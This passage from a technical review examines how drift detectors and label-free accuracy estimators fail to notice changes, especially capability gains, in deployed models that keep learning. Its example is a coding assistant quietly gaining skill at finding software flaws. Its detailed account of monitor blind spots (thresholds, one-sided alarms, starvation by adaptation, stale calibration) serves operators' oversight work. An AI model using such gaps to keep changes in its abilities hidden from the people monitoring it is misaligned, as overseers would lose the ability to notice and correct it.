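Requests can also change because new people start using the system. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed almost 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot during six months of 2024. Across the whole population, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, and requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Most of the shift came from new users, who behaved differently from the start, while individual users barely changed their habits. An analyst who had only the population figures might instead conclude that people were learning to use the system for more demanding work.

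This is the most serious rival explanation for the Codex figures, given how quickly the number of users grew. It applies less clearly to the Cursor figures, which come from a fixed group of companies, although the developers at those companies may have changed. Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat, the source of Seegmiller and Preum's drift measurements, contains an unusually high share of heavy users and automated requests, so the amount of drift in a typical product may be different.

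New users can even make the average request look easier. In the March edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) reported that the average conversation on Claude.ai involved slightly lower-paid work than before. Usage had spread to a wider range of tasks, and coding was moving to other products.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work by Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. If better models were the only cause, we would expect a jump at each release, but the increase was smooth. Anthropic suggests that users were also growing to trust the tool and trying more ambitious tasks, and that the product itself was improving. It concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, so requests lagged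 behind capability. The growth was also confined to the longest one in a thousand stretches. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, so a detector that compared typical sessions would have had little change to detect.

The link between a gain and new requests is clearest when the company announces the gain. Anthropic (2025) found that searches of electronic sources and databases rose from 0.03% to 0.49% of Claude usage after it added web search. It also found that requests for new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6% while debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%, and thought that more reliable models might be the reason. But Anthropic already knew about web search because it had built it. The studies of Cursor and Codex also cover periods in which well-publicised new models came out. When a system learns a skill from its users, no announcement prompts people to try it, so four to six weeks may underestimate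 the delay.

For the coding assistant, then, the requests would reflect the new skill only indirectly, and only after users had found it. With 10,000 requests in each sample and 32 dimensions, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap must reach about 0.027 to trigger an alarm at a 5% false-alarm rate. Even if flaw-finding requests were completely separate from all others on one dimension, users would have to send about 270 of them a day to trigger the alarm, compared with one every 100 days at the start.

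An operator who counted flaw-finding requests separately would do much better, since even five in a day would stand out. But the operator would already have to suspect that the task was worth watching, and a widely reported security flaw could prompt the same five requests even if the assistant hadn't changed.

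## Error-rate alarms on a model that keeps learning

Unlike the PSI and the tests on embeddings, an error-rate alarm depends on knowing the correct answers. It records a one for each wrong answer and a zero for each right one, and goes off when the share of ones changes by more than chance would explain. Lu and colleagues describe these detectors as the largest family in the field.

The designers of error-rate alarms had learning models in mind from the start. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) describes the usual loop, in which the model predicts, receives the true label after some time, and updates itself on that example. An error-rate alarm sits inside or beside this loop, so the model f can change while the alarm is running. The alarm might therefore seem the best classical tool for noticing a gain.

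The loop needs labels quickly. A coding assistant can get them within seconds if somebody runs its code against tests, while a lender waits a year. Operators without labels sometimes estimate the error rate from the model's own outputs instead.

### The Drift Detection Method

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in 2004. After i cases, let pᵢ be the share that the model got wrong. Its standard deviation is

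sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / i).

DDM stores two numbers, p_min and s_min. Whenever pᵢ + sᵢ falls below p_min + s_min, the current values replace the stored ones. It then applies two thresholds:

- warning, if pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min
- drift, if pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

At the drift level, the program discards the old model and trains a new one on the cases that have arrived since the warning. If the error reaches the warning level and then falls back, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm. The scikit-multiflow version, *skmultiflow.drift_detection.DDM*, waits for 30 cases before it starts testing, because a single early mistake would affect the error rate too much.

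Both thresholds lie above the stored minimum, and the only rule that responds to a fall in error updates that minimum. Suppose a model makes errors on 10% of its first 1,000 cases. Then p_min is 0.10, s_min is about 0.0095 and the drift level is about 0.128. If the model makes errors on only 5% of the next 1,000 cases, its overall error rate drops to 7.5%. DDM raises no alarm and stores the lower rate as its new baseline, which moves the drift level down to about 0.093.

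If the model then loses the gain and goes back to 10%, DDM does raise an alarm, after about 2,300 more cases. An operator would learn about the decline but not the improvement that came before it.

This follows from a result in learning theory that Gama, Medas and their co-authors use as their starting point. While the data keep coming from the same distribution, a learner's error rate should fall as it sees more examples. A falling error rate is therefore normal, and only a rise suggests that the distribution has changed. That assumption is sensible for an operator who wants to know when to discard old training data.

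DDM also works. In STAGGER, one of the paper's test problems, a model classifies objects by size, colour and shape, and the rule changes twice. A neural network that trained straight through the changes ended with an error rate of 35.1%, compared with 0.2% when it used DDM. On census data from a single point in time, where nothing should have drifted, DDM never raised an alarm.

Later detectors kept the assumption, sometimes explicitly. Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, define the problem as detecting an increase in the probability of error. They compare an average of errors weighted toward recent cases with the plain average of all cases so far, and raise an alarm if the weighted average is too far above the plain one. They acknowledge that drift can leave the error rate unchanged, but they call such cases very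 rare and assume for the rest of the paper that drift always increases error. Their baseline also moves, since every correct answer lowers the plain average.

### Page–Hinkley and ADWIN

The Page–Hinkley test adds up small deviations until they amount to something. In its one-sided form, the program takes each new error value e (0 or 1), subtracts the average error so far and a small tolerance δ, and adds the result to a running sum S:

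S = max(0, previous S + e − average − δ).

It raises an alarm when S passes a threshold λ. The tolerance makes S shrink while the error rate is steady, and a lasting rise in errors makes it grow. *PageHinkley* in CapyMOA, a Python library for data streams, defaults to 0.005 for δ and 50 for λ, and uses a forgetting factor that slightly reduces old evidence at each step. The R package datadriftR (2025) has the same floor at zero. With that floor, a run of correct answers can lower S to 0 but no further.

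A two-sided version keeps a second sum for falls in the error rate. The software package irithyll-core implements the Page–Hinkley test this way and also defaults to 0.005 and 50. If a model's error rate drops from 10% to 5% and the reference stays fixed at 10%, the second sum grows by 0.045 per case on average and reaches 50 after about 1,100 cases.

But the usual reference is the running average, and the improved model's own results pull that average down. If the model had handled only 300 cases before it improved, the sum would peak about 2,700 cases later, at about 21 on average, and then decline. The test would probably never signal the gain. With 10,000 earlier cases, the average would move much more slowly, and the alarm would come after about 1,200 cases.

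*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, so that users would not have to guess how quickly their data would change. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values instead of a running sum, and tries many ways of cutting the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it reports a change and drops the oldest data until the averages no longer differ that much. Otherwise the window keeps growing.

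Lu and colleagues give the test statistic as the absolute difference between the two averages, so ADWIN responds to a fall in error as readily as to a rise. Its reference also moves after a gain, but only once it has raised the alarm. Small gains take longer to detect because the number of cases ADWIN needs grows with the inverse square of the difference, so halving the gain roughly quadruples the wait.

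### Direction is a setting

Whether an error alarm can signal improvement often depends on one argument in the code. CapyMOA's *HDDMAverage*, a detector that compares averages of the error stream, offers a two-sided test, which is the default, and a one-sided test. Its documentation describes the one-sided test as detecting only increases in the monitored average, "i.e. performance degradation". The same detector in scikit-multiflow, *skmultiflow.drift_detection.HDDM_A*, also monitors both increases and decreases in error unless the user turns off two-sided monitoring.

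Defaults can differ even within one package. In Menelaus, another Python library, the Page–Hinkley test responds only to increases by default, while the closely related CUSUM test responds to increases and decreases. The default Page–Hinkley test therefore detects decline and misses improvement when its input is a stream of errors, and does the reverse when its input is a stream of correct answers coded as ones. An operator could switch between these behaviors without noticing.

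A two-sided test is also of little use if the program that uses it responds to changes in only one direction. MOA's *HoeffdingAdaptiveTree* is a decision tree that learns from a stream and uses ADWIN to track the accuracy of each branch. It replaces a branch when the branch's accuracy falls and a newly grown one is more accurate. ADWIN can also detect a rise in accuracy, but the tree does not respond to one.

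Some drift detectors can detect improvement as well as decline, contrary to a common complaint. The operator of the hypothetical coding assistant, which usually has an error rate of 8%, could run a two-sided Page–Hinkley test against a fixed reference. If the error rate fell to 3%, the test would raise an alarm after about 1,100 requests, or less than three hours of traffic, provided somebody scored each answer immediately.

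The assistant's new skill at finding software flaws lowers the overall error rate by 0.00000055, about 1/9,000 of the default tolerance δ. The test subtracts δ at every step, so the gain never accumulates, even with more traffic.

### Little room below a low error rate

A two-sided detector can still be unable to signal improvement. For example, an operator might score answers in batches of 200 and raise an alarm when a batch's error rate is more than three standard deviations from the normal rate. If the normal rate is 2%, the standard deviation for a batch is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 200), or about 0.99 percentage points. The limits are therefore 4.97% and −0.97%, and no batch can cross the lower one because an error rate can't be negative.

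Ten errors in a batch trigger the upper limit. No batch can trigger the lower limit, because that would require a negative error rate. A batch with no errors shouldn't raise an alarm anyway, since a model with a 2% error rate produces about one error-free batch in every 57.

Larger batches make improvement easier to detect. The lower limit rises above zero once a batch has more than 441 cases, although just above that size only a batch with no errors would trigger an alarm. With 2,000 cases per batch, 21 errors or fewer would trigger it. If the true error rate had halved to 1%, this would happen in about 64% of batches. The operator can also combine batches. Two batches of 200 in a row with no errors would occur by chance only about three times in 10,000, so together they are better evidence of improvement than either batch alone.

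Cumulative tests have the same imbalance in a milder form. With a fixed reference error rate of 2% and the default settings, Page–Hinkley needs about 3,300 cases to detect a drop to zero errors, but only about 105 to detect a jump to 50%. If the reference rate is below 0.5%, even a drop to zero is smaller than the test's tolerance, so the test doesn't detect it.

Operators tend to score tasks that a model already does well, so the scores may not reflect capability gains. An assistant that passes 98% of routine tests can improve by at most two percentage points on them, even if it learns to do much harder work.

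### A lower error rate can have other causes

A two-sided alarm can signal improvement when the model has not improved. Suppose half of an assistant's requests are simple, with a 4% error rate, and half are hard, with a 12% error rate. The overall rate is 8%. If simple requests grow to three quarters of the traffic, the overall rate falls to 6% even though the error rate on each type of request is unchanged.

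A shift toward harder requests can hide a real gain. If the error rate falls by two percentage points on both kinds of request, to 2% and 10%, while hard requests grow to three quarters of the traffic, the overall rate is still 8% (0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 10%). Cursor's users moved in this direction when stronger models came out, sending more complex work. An operator who tracked the two kinds of request separately would see both improvements.

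### The adaptive forest and its monitor

A learning model can also remove the evidence an alarm depends on. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) examines error alarms on models that repair themselves.

Their main model was an adaptive random forest, a set of ten decision trees that vote on each answer. The forest learns in two ways. After every labelled case, each tree updates the statistics in its leaves, the end points where it makes predictions. Each tree also has its own internal ADWIN detector. When the detector gives a warning, the forest starts training a replacement tree in the background, and when the detector confirms the change, the replacement takes over.

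Outside the forest, a separate monitor received the same stream of errors. Its purpose was to tell a person that something had changed. It was a one-sided cumulative test, close to Page–Hinkley but with a fixed reference:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − p₀ − δ),

where eₜ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, p₀ is the error rate before the change and δ is 0.01. The alarm goes off when S reaches the threshold λ.

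The task was simple enough that the researchers knew the exact size of each change. Each case was two random numbers, and the right answer depended on whether their sum was above zero. At a set moment, the researchers raised this cut-off, which changed the right answer for every case whose sum fell between the old and new values. The resulting jump in the error rate, Δe, ranged from 2 to 50 percentage points.

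If the forest had stopped learning, the monitor could have detected the change easily. The evidence S would have grown by Δe − δ per case, so a 33-point jump in error would have brought it to 50 after about 156 cases. But the forest adapted sooner than that. After the largest change, the error rate initially jumped by 50 points, but when the researchers averaged the errors over an ordinary sliding window, the apparent rise was only about 2 points.

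### How much evidence a short burst can supply

Minato and colleagues call this failure "starvation", and they derive a bound for it. Suppose the error rate stays Δe above normal for W cases and then returns to where it was. Let s₀ be the value of S when the change happens, let μ = Δe − δ be the average evidence per case, and let S* be the highest value S reaches during the burst. Then

P(S* ≥ λ) ≤ W × exp(−(2 / W) × (λ − s₀ − μW)₊²).

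μW is the evidence the burst supplies on average. The bracket is the amount by which μW falls short of the threshold, and the small plus sign means a negative shortfall counts as zero. A large shortfall makes an alarm during the burst very unlikely.

With s₀ = 0, a jump of 33 points that lasts for 80 cases supplies an average of 0.32 × 80 = 25.6 units of evidence. With λ = 50, the shortfall is 24.4, and the probability of an alarm is at most about 0.003%. With λ = 25, there is no shortfall, and the bound is 80, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The formula gives only an upper bound on the probability of an alarm, so it can show that a detector will almost certainly miss a jump but not that it will detect one.

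It also covers only the burst itself. A cumulative test that runs long enough will eventually cross any threshold by chance, and an alarm raised this way gives no information about the change.

### Ordinary learning absorbed almost all of the signal

To find out which kind of learning removed the errors, the researchers replayed each stream from the change onward with four versions of the forest. One was frozen, one could adjust its leaves but not replace trees, one could also replace one tree, and one learned as normal.

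Adjusting the leaves accounted for 98.6% of the excess error that learning removed. The first replacement of a tree accounted for 0.71% and later replacements for 0.56%. These shares depend on the order in which the researchers switched the mechanisms on, but the gap is so wide that no plausible reordering seems likely to reverse it.

The effect on the alarm was less lopsided. With λ = 50 and a jump of 33 points, the monitor detected the change in 49 of 100 runs when the forest could not replace trees, in 18 when it could replace one, and in none when it could replace them freely. The 49% detection rate suggests that leaf learning alone had reduced the evidence to near the threshold, so a small further loss could prevent detection in many runs.

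The leaf result is the more troubling one for operators. Software can log the replacement of a tree because it is a discrete event, but leaf adjustments happen after every case, and operators wouldn't think of them as updates.

### Missed alarms at each threshold

With λ = 50, a cautious setting, the monitor caught fewer than 1% of changes at any size. With λ = 25, it missed every change below 11 points because the signal was too weak. It missed only 8% of changes of around 33 points, but the miss rate rose again for larger changes, reaching 96% at 50 points.

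A bigger change provides more evidence and would be easier to detect in a frozen model, but in a model that keeps learning it also triggers faster learning. The average peak of S was about 5 for the smallest changes, rose to about 33 for jumps of 19 to 25 points, and fell to about 19 for a jump of 50. A threshold of 50 is above all of these averages. A threshold of 25 is below the average for jumps of 19 to 25 points, but above the averages for the smallest changes and the jump of 50.

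Even when the alarm worked, it was often late. In one set of runs with λ = 25, the monitor raised an alarm more than 95% of the time, but in 88% of runs the forest had already replaced its first tree.

Lowering λ to 8 solved most of this, and the monitor then reliably caught jumps above 15 points. But it also produced false alarms at a rate that Minato and colleagues consider too high when the model makes some errors even in normal conditions, as nearly every real model does. By their calibration, a threshold of about 22 works for jumps between 20 and 40 points. For jumps below 12 points, no threshold catches the change while staying within their false-alarm limit.

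### When windowed detectors do better

ADWIN does not accumulate evidence towards a threshold, so a short burst of errors does not make it fail in the same way. Minato and colleagues compared the methods on simulated financial series containing a total of 1,080 changes. They tested the adaptive forest alongside a single tree and a static forest, neither of which had internal drift detectors.

| Monitor | Model | Changes detected |
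|---|---|---|
| Page–Hinkley | Single tree | 932 |
| Page–Hinkley | Static forest | 913 |
| Page–Hinkley | Adaptive forest | 0 |
| ADWIN | Static forest | 959 |
| ADWIN | Adaptive forest | 1,063 |

ADWIN's advantage depends on how often it checks. River, the Python library used in these experiments, runs ADWIN's test only once every 32 cases by default. When the forest's internal detectors checked after every case and the external ADWIN kept the default, the external ADWIN missed more than half of all jumps above 35 points. When both checked after every case, it missed fewer than 5% of jumps above 30 points. It then had a slight advantage over the internal detectors, because it received the combined errors of ten trees, which are less noisy than those of one.

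Another windowed method, KSWIN, uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare recent values with earlier ones. It caught every change in the financial series, where the model had made no errors before the change. On streams where the model normally made some errors, KSWIN produced eight or nine false alarms per thousand cases before any change. It caught 71% of changes there, compared with 89% for ADWIN and 93% for the cumulative test. All windowed tests lose power when the burst of errors is short relative to the window.

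Noisier data caused too many alarms instead. On one stream from INSECTS, a collection of real-world data, Page–Hinkley raised 86 alarms on the adaptive forest for one true change, compared with seven on a single tree. The forest kept replacing trees because of noise, and each barely trained replacement caused a new burst of errors.

The study comes closest to testing improvement with another INSECTS stream, which has five abrupt changes. The error rate fell at three of them, by 13 to 27 points. Page–Hinkley did not reliably track the changes with either the forest or the single tree, and it raised alarms at about the rate expected from noise.

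Freezing the model restores the alarm but makes the model less accurate after a change. After the largest simulated change, the static forest was right about 74.5% of the time, compared with about 98.5% for the adaptive one. Minato and colleagues also outline a design in which the forest delays learning until the monitor raises an alarm, but they have not tested it.

### A steady error rate and a different model

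The experiments show that learning can hide a change on a measured task. They include no unmeasured task, so they provide no direct evidence about an assistant that gains a skill nobody is scoring. The controlled tests used abrupt changes, and the correct answer was available before the next prediction. The models were collections of decision trees, and the researchers leave neural networks to future work. A language model that learns gradually could behave differently.

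One inference carries over because it depends more on arithmetic than on trees. The forest had the same low error rate before the change and soon after it, even though it was applying a different rule. f₁ was very different from f₀, and the later forest could do something the earlier one could not. A flat error chart is therefore compatible with both a model that has stayed the same and one that has learned a great deal. Some newer sequential tests would raise even fewer alarms, because they are designed not to respond to a rise in error below a chosen tolerance.

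An operator could try to watch the learning directly by tracking River's count of the trees the forest has replaced. After medium and large changes, the time of the first replacement was a fair guide to when the excess error would halve (rank correlations of 0.73 and 0.78), but a poor guide to when the forest would fully recover. Even with no change, the forest replaced a tree about every 170 cases, and the count leaves out the leaf adjustments that accounted for almost all of the learning.

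## Estimating accuracy without labels

An error-rate alarm needs correct answers, or labels, which are often not available in time. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that the delay varies widely. Anyone can check a forecast of tomorrow's share price a day later, but other labels take far longer or never arrive. A lender never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Mougan Navarro (2025) adds in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* that even when labels do arrive, none exist between a model's prediction and its use, when an operator could still stop a bad prediction from being used.

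Operators without labels used to monitor inputs for drift, hoping it would reveal a fall in performance. Many input shifts don't reduce performance, so this method can lead to needless retraining. A newer approach estimates accuracy from the model's outputs.

Most classifiers give each possible answer a probability, and the highest probability is the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if it is right on 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8, and likewise at every other level. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so an operator first has to compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on labelled reference data.

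### A cut-off that reproduces the known error

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC). Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 labelled cases right. The operator sets a confidence cut-off so that 800 of those cases lie above it. If 700 of 1,000 new, unlabelled cases lie above the same cut-off, the estimated accuracy on the new cases is 70%.

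In symbols, the operator chooses t so that

share of labelled cases with s(f(x)) < t = error rate on labelled cases,

and then calculates

estimated error rate = share of new cases with s(f(x)) < t.

Here s is a score computed from the model's probabilities. It can be the confidence or the negative entropy, Σ p × ln p, which is near zero when one answer has almost all the probability and lower when several answers share it. The number of cases above the cut-off has to match the number the model got right, 800 in this example, but they need not be the same cases. ATC can therefore estimate accuracy well without identifying which answers are wrong.

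Garg and colleagues tested ATC mainly on image classifiers, keeping each model fixed while they changed the images. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. "Average confidence" uses the mean confidence as the estimate. "Disagreement" trains the model twice from different random starts and uses the share of cases on which the two copies differ as the estimated error rate.

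| Test data | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, collected afresh | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, digitally corrupted | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Animals of familiar types | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals of new types | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects of new types | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

These were large improvements over earlier methods. The last two rows are the most relevant to unmeasured tasks. In those rows, the classes were the same as in training, but the examples were of kinds the model had never seen, such as unfamiliar breeds of dog. Every method did much worse on these examples.

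### Averaging calibrated probabilities

Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) estimates a model's performance directly from its predicted probabilities. *Confidence-based Performance Estimation (CBPE)*, part of the documentation for the open-source monitoring library NannyML, sets out the steps for a binary classifier.

Suppose a fraud detector gives three payments fraud probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and flags any payment above 0.5. If the probabilities are calibrated, the two flags are right with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, and the decision to let the third payment through is right with probability 0.8. The estimated accuracy is the mean of these three, about 77%. Other measures can be estimated the same way. For example, the estimated precision (the share of flags that are right) is the mean of 0.9 and 0.6, or 75%.

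Few models are calibrated from the start, so NannyML uses labelled reference data to fit a calibrator, a rule that converts each raw score into the share of cases with similar scores that turned out positive. NannyML keeps the calibrator only if it reduces calibration error on reference cases that weren't used to fit it.

Kivimäki, Nurminen and their co-authors proved that the method's estimates of accuracy are unbiased if calibration is perfect. In *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025) extended the guarantees to other measures, such as precision, and then tested the method with imperfect calibration. They trained a model on each of eight public datasets and estimated its accuracy on 1,000 batches of 500 cases. On data like the training data, the average error was at most 0.4 percentage points. Chance alone would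 produce a larger error in a typical batch, so overestimates and underestimates probably cancelled out in these averages.

On shifted data, the average error in estimated accuracy was below 4 points for six datasets and 6.2 points for a seventh. For the eighth, from an online tutoring system, it was 31.6 points. The model's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 58.6%, but the estimate was still about 90% because the model stayed confident while its answers got worse. Across the datasets, calibration error was strongly correlated with the error in estimated accuracy (0.96).

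Neither method is always better. In the earlier study, Kivimäki, Nurminen and their co-authors simulated a model whose accuracy fell from 89.7% to 83.8%. Average confidence, which gives the same accuracy estimate as CBPE, tracked the decline correctly, while ATC's estimates were increasingly too low. But the simulation guaranteed that the model stayed calibrated, which is the one condition average confidence needs to be accurate.

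### Why no estimator works everywhere

Garg and colleagues also proved that no estimator can work for every kind of change in the data. A made-up clinic shows why. Its model diagnoses flu whenever a patient has a cough. In the labelled data, 10% of patients have flu. Coughs occur in 80% of patients with flu and 20% of those without it, so the model is right 80% of the time. Later, the share of patients who cough rises from 26% to 44%, and no test results are in yet.

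An epidemic would explain this. If 40% of patients now have flu and the symptoms are the same as before, 44% of patients will cough and the model will still be right 80% of the time. But the clinic may just be seeing more people with coughs, each as likely to have flu as a coughing patient was before (about 31%). In that case, the model is right only 68% of the time. The inputs and the model's outputs are identical in both cases, so no calculation based on them alone can show whether accuracy is 80% or 68%.

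In general, an operator can estimate accuracy on new data only by making assumptions that determine how likely each answer is for a given input. An estimator built on one assumption will be wrong when a different one holds. NannyML's documentation describes CBPE as reliable when the mix of familiar kinds of input changes, but not under concept drift. Later versions of the method, described by Perrakis (2024) and by Kivimäki (2025) in *Confidence-based monitoring*, handle changes in the mix of inputs better.

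### Estimators for language models

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens rather than to a short list of classes. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) measured the entropy of these probabilities throughout each answer. They trained a small classifier to predict from the entropy whether the answer was correct, then averaged its predictions over a set of questions to estimate the model's accuracy.

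They tested nine models of 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten mathematics and science benchmarks. With labelled answers from one easy and one hard benchmark, the estimates for the other eight were off by 3 to 15 percentage points on average, depending on the model. With labels from a single benchmark, the typical error was 20 to 27 points. The best version of ATC did as well as the new classifier on the easy-and-hard pair. It did better across all the combinations they tried, with a median error of 8 points compared with the classifier's 13.

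Performance was harder to predict on ordinary chat. Because chat has no answer key, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro had another language model grade the answers and tried to predict the average grade for each of 11 categories of request. The predictions followed the grades closely for four of the nine models. For the other five, the correlation was weak or absent, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

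Operators can also have a model grade every answer instead of predicting accuracy, though this costs more. Such grades are unreliable when the grader can't work out the answer itself. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), Claude Opus rejected 30.7% of correct answers to questions about solar-cell research when it had no answer key.

### Agreement between models

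Agreement-based estimators rely on the idea that models which agree are probably right. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), three models inferred people's ethnicity from their names. Across eight settings, their rate of agreement had a rank correlation of 0.98 with their accuracy. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), models read eye charts. One model agreed with the majority on 97.2% of symbols and was right on 97.0%, while another agreed on 44.2% and was right on 43.0%.

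*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement to calibrate a model's confidence without labels. When the method was calibrated on some languages and tested on others, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's raw token probabilities.

Models can also agree on the same mistake. In *NepPlural* (2026), three language models sorted Nepali comments about migration by the type of person speaking. They agreed with one another but scored only 0.32 to 0.39 against human labels, while a human annotator scored 0.80. The instructions forced them to choose a type even when none fitted, and they all made the same kind of error. They did far better once they could abstain, but an operator who checked only agreement would not have noticed the problem.

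Agreement is also less informative when a task has no single right answer. *CoEval* (2026) combines the scores of several leading models from different families. On science questions with definite answers, the combined scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the truth. On open-ended summaries, their correlation with a standard quality measure, itself a rough guide, was only 0.23.

Capability gains are a further problem for estimating accuracy from agreement, because a model that becomes more accurate than its peers will start to disagree with them. Suppose the majority of a fixed group of models is right on 80 of 100 questions. An assistant gives the same answers on those 80 and the same wrong answers as the majority on ten more, so it has 80% accuracy and 90% agreement. If it then learns to answer those ten correctly, its accuracy rises to 90% and its agreement falls to 80%. An operator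 who used agreement to estimate accuracy would conclude that the assistant had become worse.

### When the model itself changes

Most of these methods assume a fixed model. Garg and colleagues state this assumption, and Kivimäki, Nurminen and their co-authors reason that if a model is fixed, any lasting change in its performance must come from the data. Newer work still makes the assumption. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) calibrates each class separately and reports 43% lower estimation error than earlier methods on real-world classification, but it fits the calibration to one trained network, using labelled data from before the network's release.

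If the network keeps learning, that calibration goes out of date. Suppose a model answers half its questions with a raw confidence of 0.95 and gets 92% of them right. It answers the other half with a raw confidence of 0.75 and gets 68% right. The calibrator converts 0.95 to 0.92 and 0.75 to 0.68, so the estimated accuracy is 80%, which is correct.

The model now learns from its users and becomes right on 92% of each half, but its confidence scores stay the same. The old calibrator converts them as before, so the estimate is still 80%. Alternatively, further training may raise every score to 0.95 without correcting any answers, and the estimate then rises to 92%.

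| | True accuracy | Estimate with the old calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80% | 80% |
| Better answers, same confidence | 92% | 80% |
| Same answers, more confidence | 80% | 92% |

ATC fails in the same way. If the scores don't change, 80% of answers stay above the old cut-off, so the estimate stays at 80% however many answers are right. If training lifts every score above the cut-off, the estimate is 100%.

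These are extreme cases. A model that learns to do a task will often become more confident at it, so the estimate may at least move in the right direction. But confidence can also change for trivial reasons. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro warn that new prompt instructions or answer formats can shift entropy when capability hasn't changed, and they advise retraining the estimator whenever the serving configuration changes. If an agent's harness rewrites its own prompts, the estimator could need retraining very often.

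On a measured task, the operator can simply run the updated model on the old labelled cases, measure its accuracy there and fit a new calibrator. With 500 cases, chance typically moves measured accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, so a rise from 80% to 92% would be obvious. The program can repeat this after every update, provided the model never trains on those cases. The impossibility proof doesn't rule this out, because updating the model doesn't change the right answers to the old cases. The operator can then use the estimator to estimate the updated model's accuracy on live traffic, where the mix of cases may be different.

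Grades from another model can follow a gain without a new calibration. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction based on how often the grader accepts right and wrong answers. If a grader accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, then

estimated accuracy = (share accepted − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10).

Suppose a grader accepts 70% of a model's correct answers and 10% of its incorrect ones. It accepts 58% of all answers when the model's true accuracy is 80%, and 65.2% when accuracy rises to 92%. In both cases, we can recover the true accuracy by subtracting 0.1 from the acceptance rate and dividing by 0.6, the difference between the grader's two rates. This works only while the grader's error rates stay the same, and a more capable model may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

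A few researchers have designed estimators for models that change. In *AETTA*, Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024) estimated the accuracy of models that adapt to new, unlabelled data after release. They based their estimates on how often the current model's normal answers differed from those it gave with random parts of the network switched off. Across six ways of adapting, their estimates were on average 19.8 percentage points more accurate than those of four existing methods. They used the estimates to decide when to restore a model that had adapted badly, but the same method could in principle detect successful adaptation.

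### Alarms for better as well as worse

Accuracy estimates made without labels can rise as well as fall, so the alarm limits determine whether an operator learns of an improvement. According to NannyML's *Thresholds*, the library's standard-deviation limits are three standard deviations above and below the reference average by default, and the user can switch off either one. If the estimated accuracy averaged 80% over the reference period with a standard deviation of 1 point, the limits would be 77% and 83%. An estimate of 92% from a freshly calibrated estimator would then raise an alarm.

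The false estimate of 92% from a model that had only become more confident would do the same. As with error-rate alarms, an improvement is hard to detect in a model that is already very accurate, because its accuracy can't rise much further. If the calculated upper limit is above 100%, NannyML replaces it with 100%, so no estimate can exceed it.

Applying a one-sided rule like DDM's to the estimated errors would alert an operator only to declines in accuracy. Some newer label-free tests are also designed to raise an alarm only for harmful changes.

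### A task without a calibration

For the coding assistant from the first section, even a perfectly calibrated estimate of overall accuracy would hardly change, because so few of its requests involve finding software flaws.

The operator could keep a separate accuracy estimate for flaw-finding, but calibrating it would require flaw-finding tasks with known answers, and an operator who had those could score the assistant on them directly. The estimators depend on a calibration made for an earlier version of the model, on a task with definite answers. The operator has no calibration for an unmeasured task, and many such tasks, such as persuading or negotiating, may have no definite answers to calibrate against.

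Using the calibration from everyday coding would be risky, because ATC's estimates were off by an average of 11 to 18 points on new types of animal and object, and those tasks were much closer to the original than flaw-finding is to routine Python fixes. Still, the assistant's success rate rises by 55 points, and a rough estimate might detect a change that large. An operator could give the assistant 50 flaw-finding tasks before and after a series of updates and compare its confidence without an answer key. This would fail if the assistant had already been just as confident when it was wrong 95% of the time, as the model for the tutoring data nearly was. Somebody would also have to think of flaw-finding and set the tasks, since live traffic would supply almost none.

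## Tests designed to ignore harmless change

Most drift detectors raise alarms over harmless changes. Suppose a model sorts cases into two groups that are easy to tell apart, and one group shrinks from 70% of cases to 30%. The PSI or a two-sample test on the inputs would soon detect this, but the model would still be right about as often as before.

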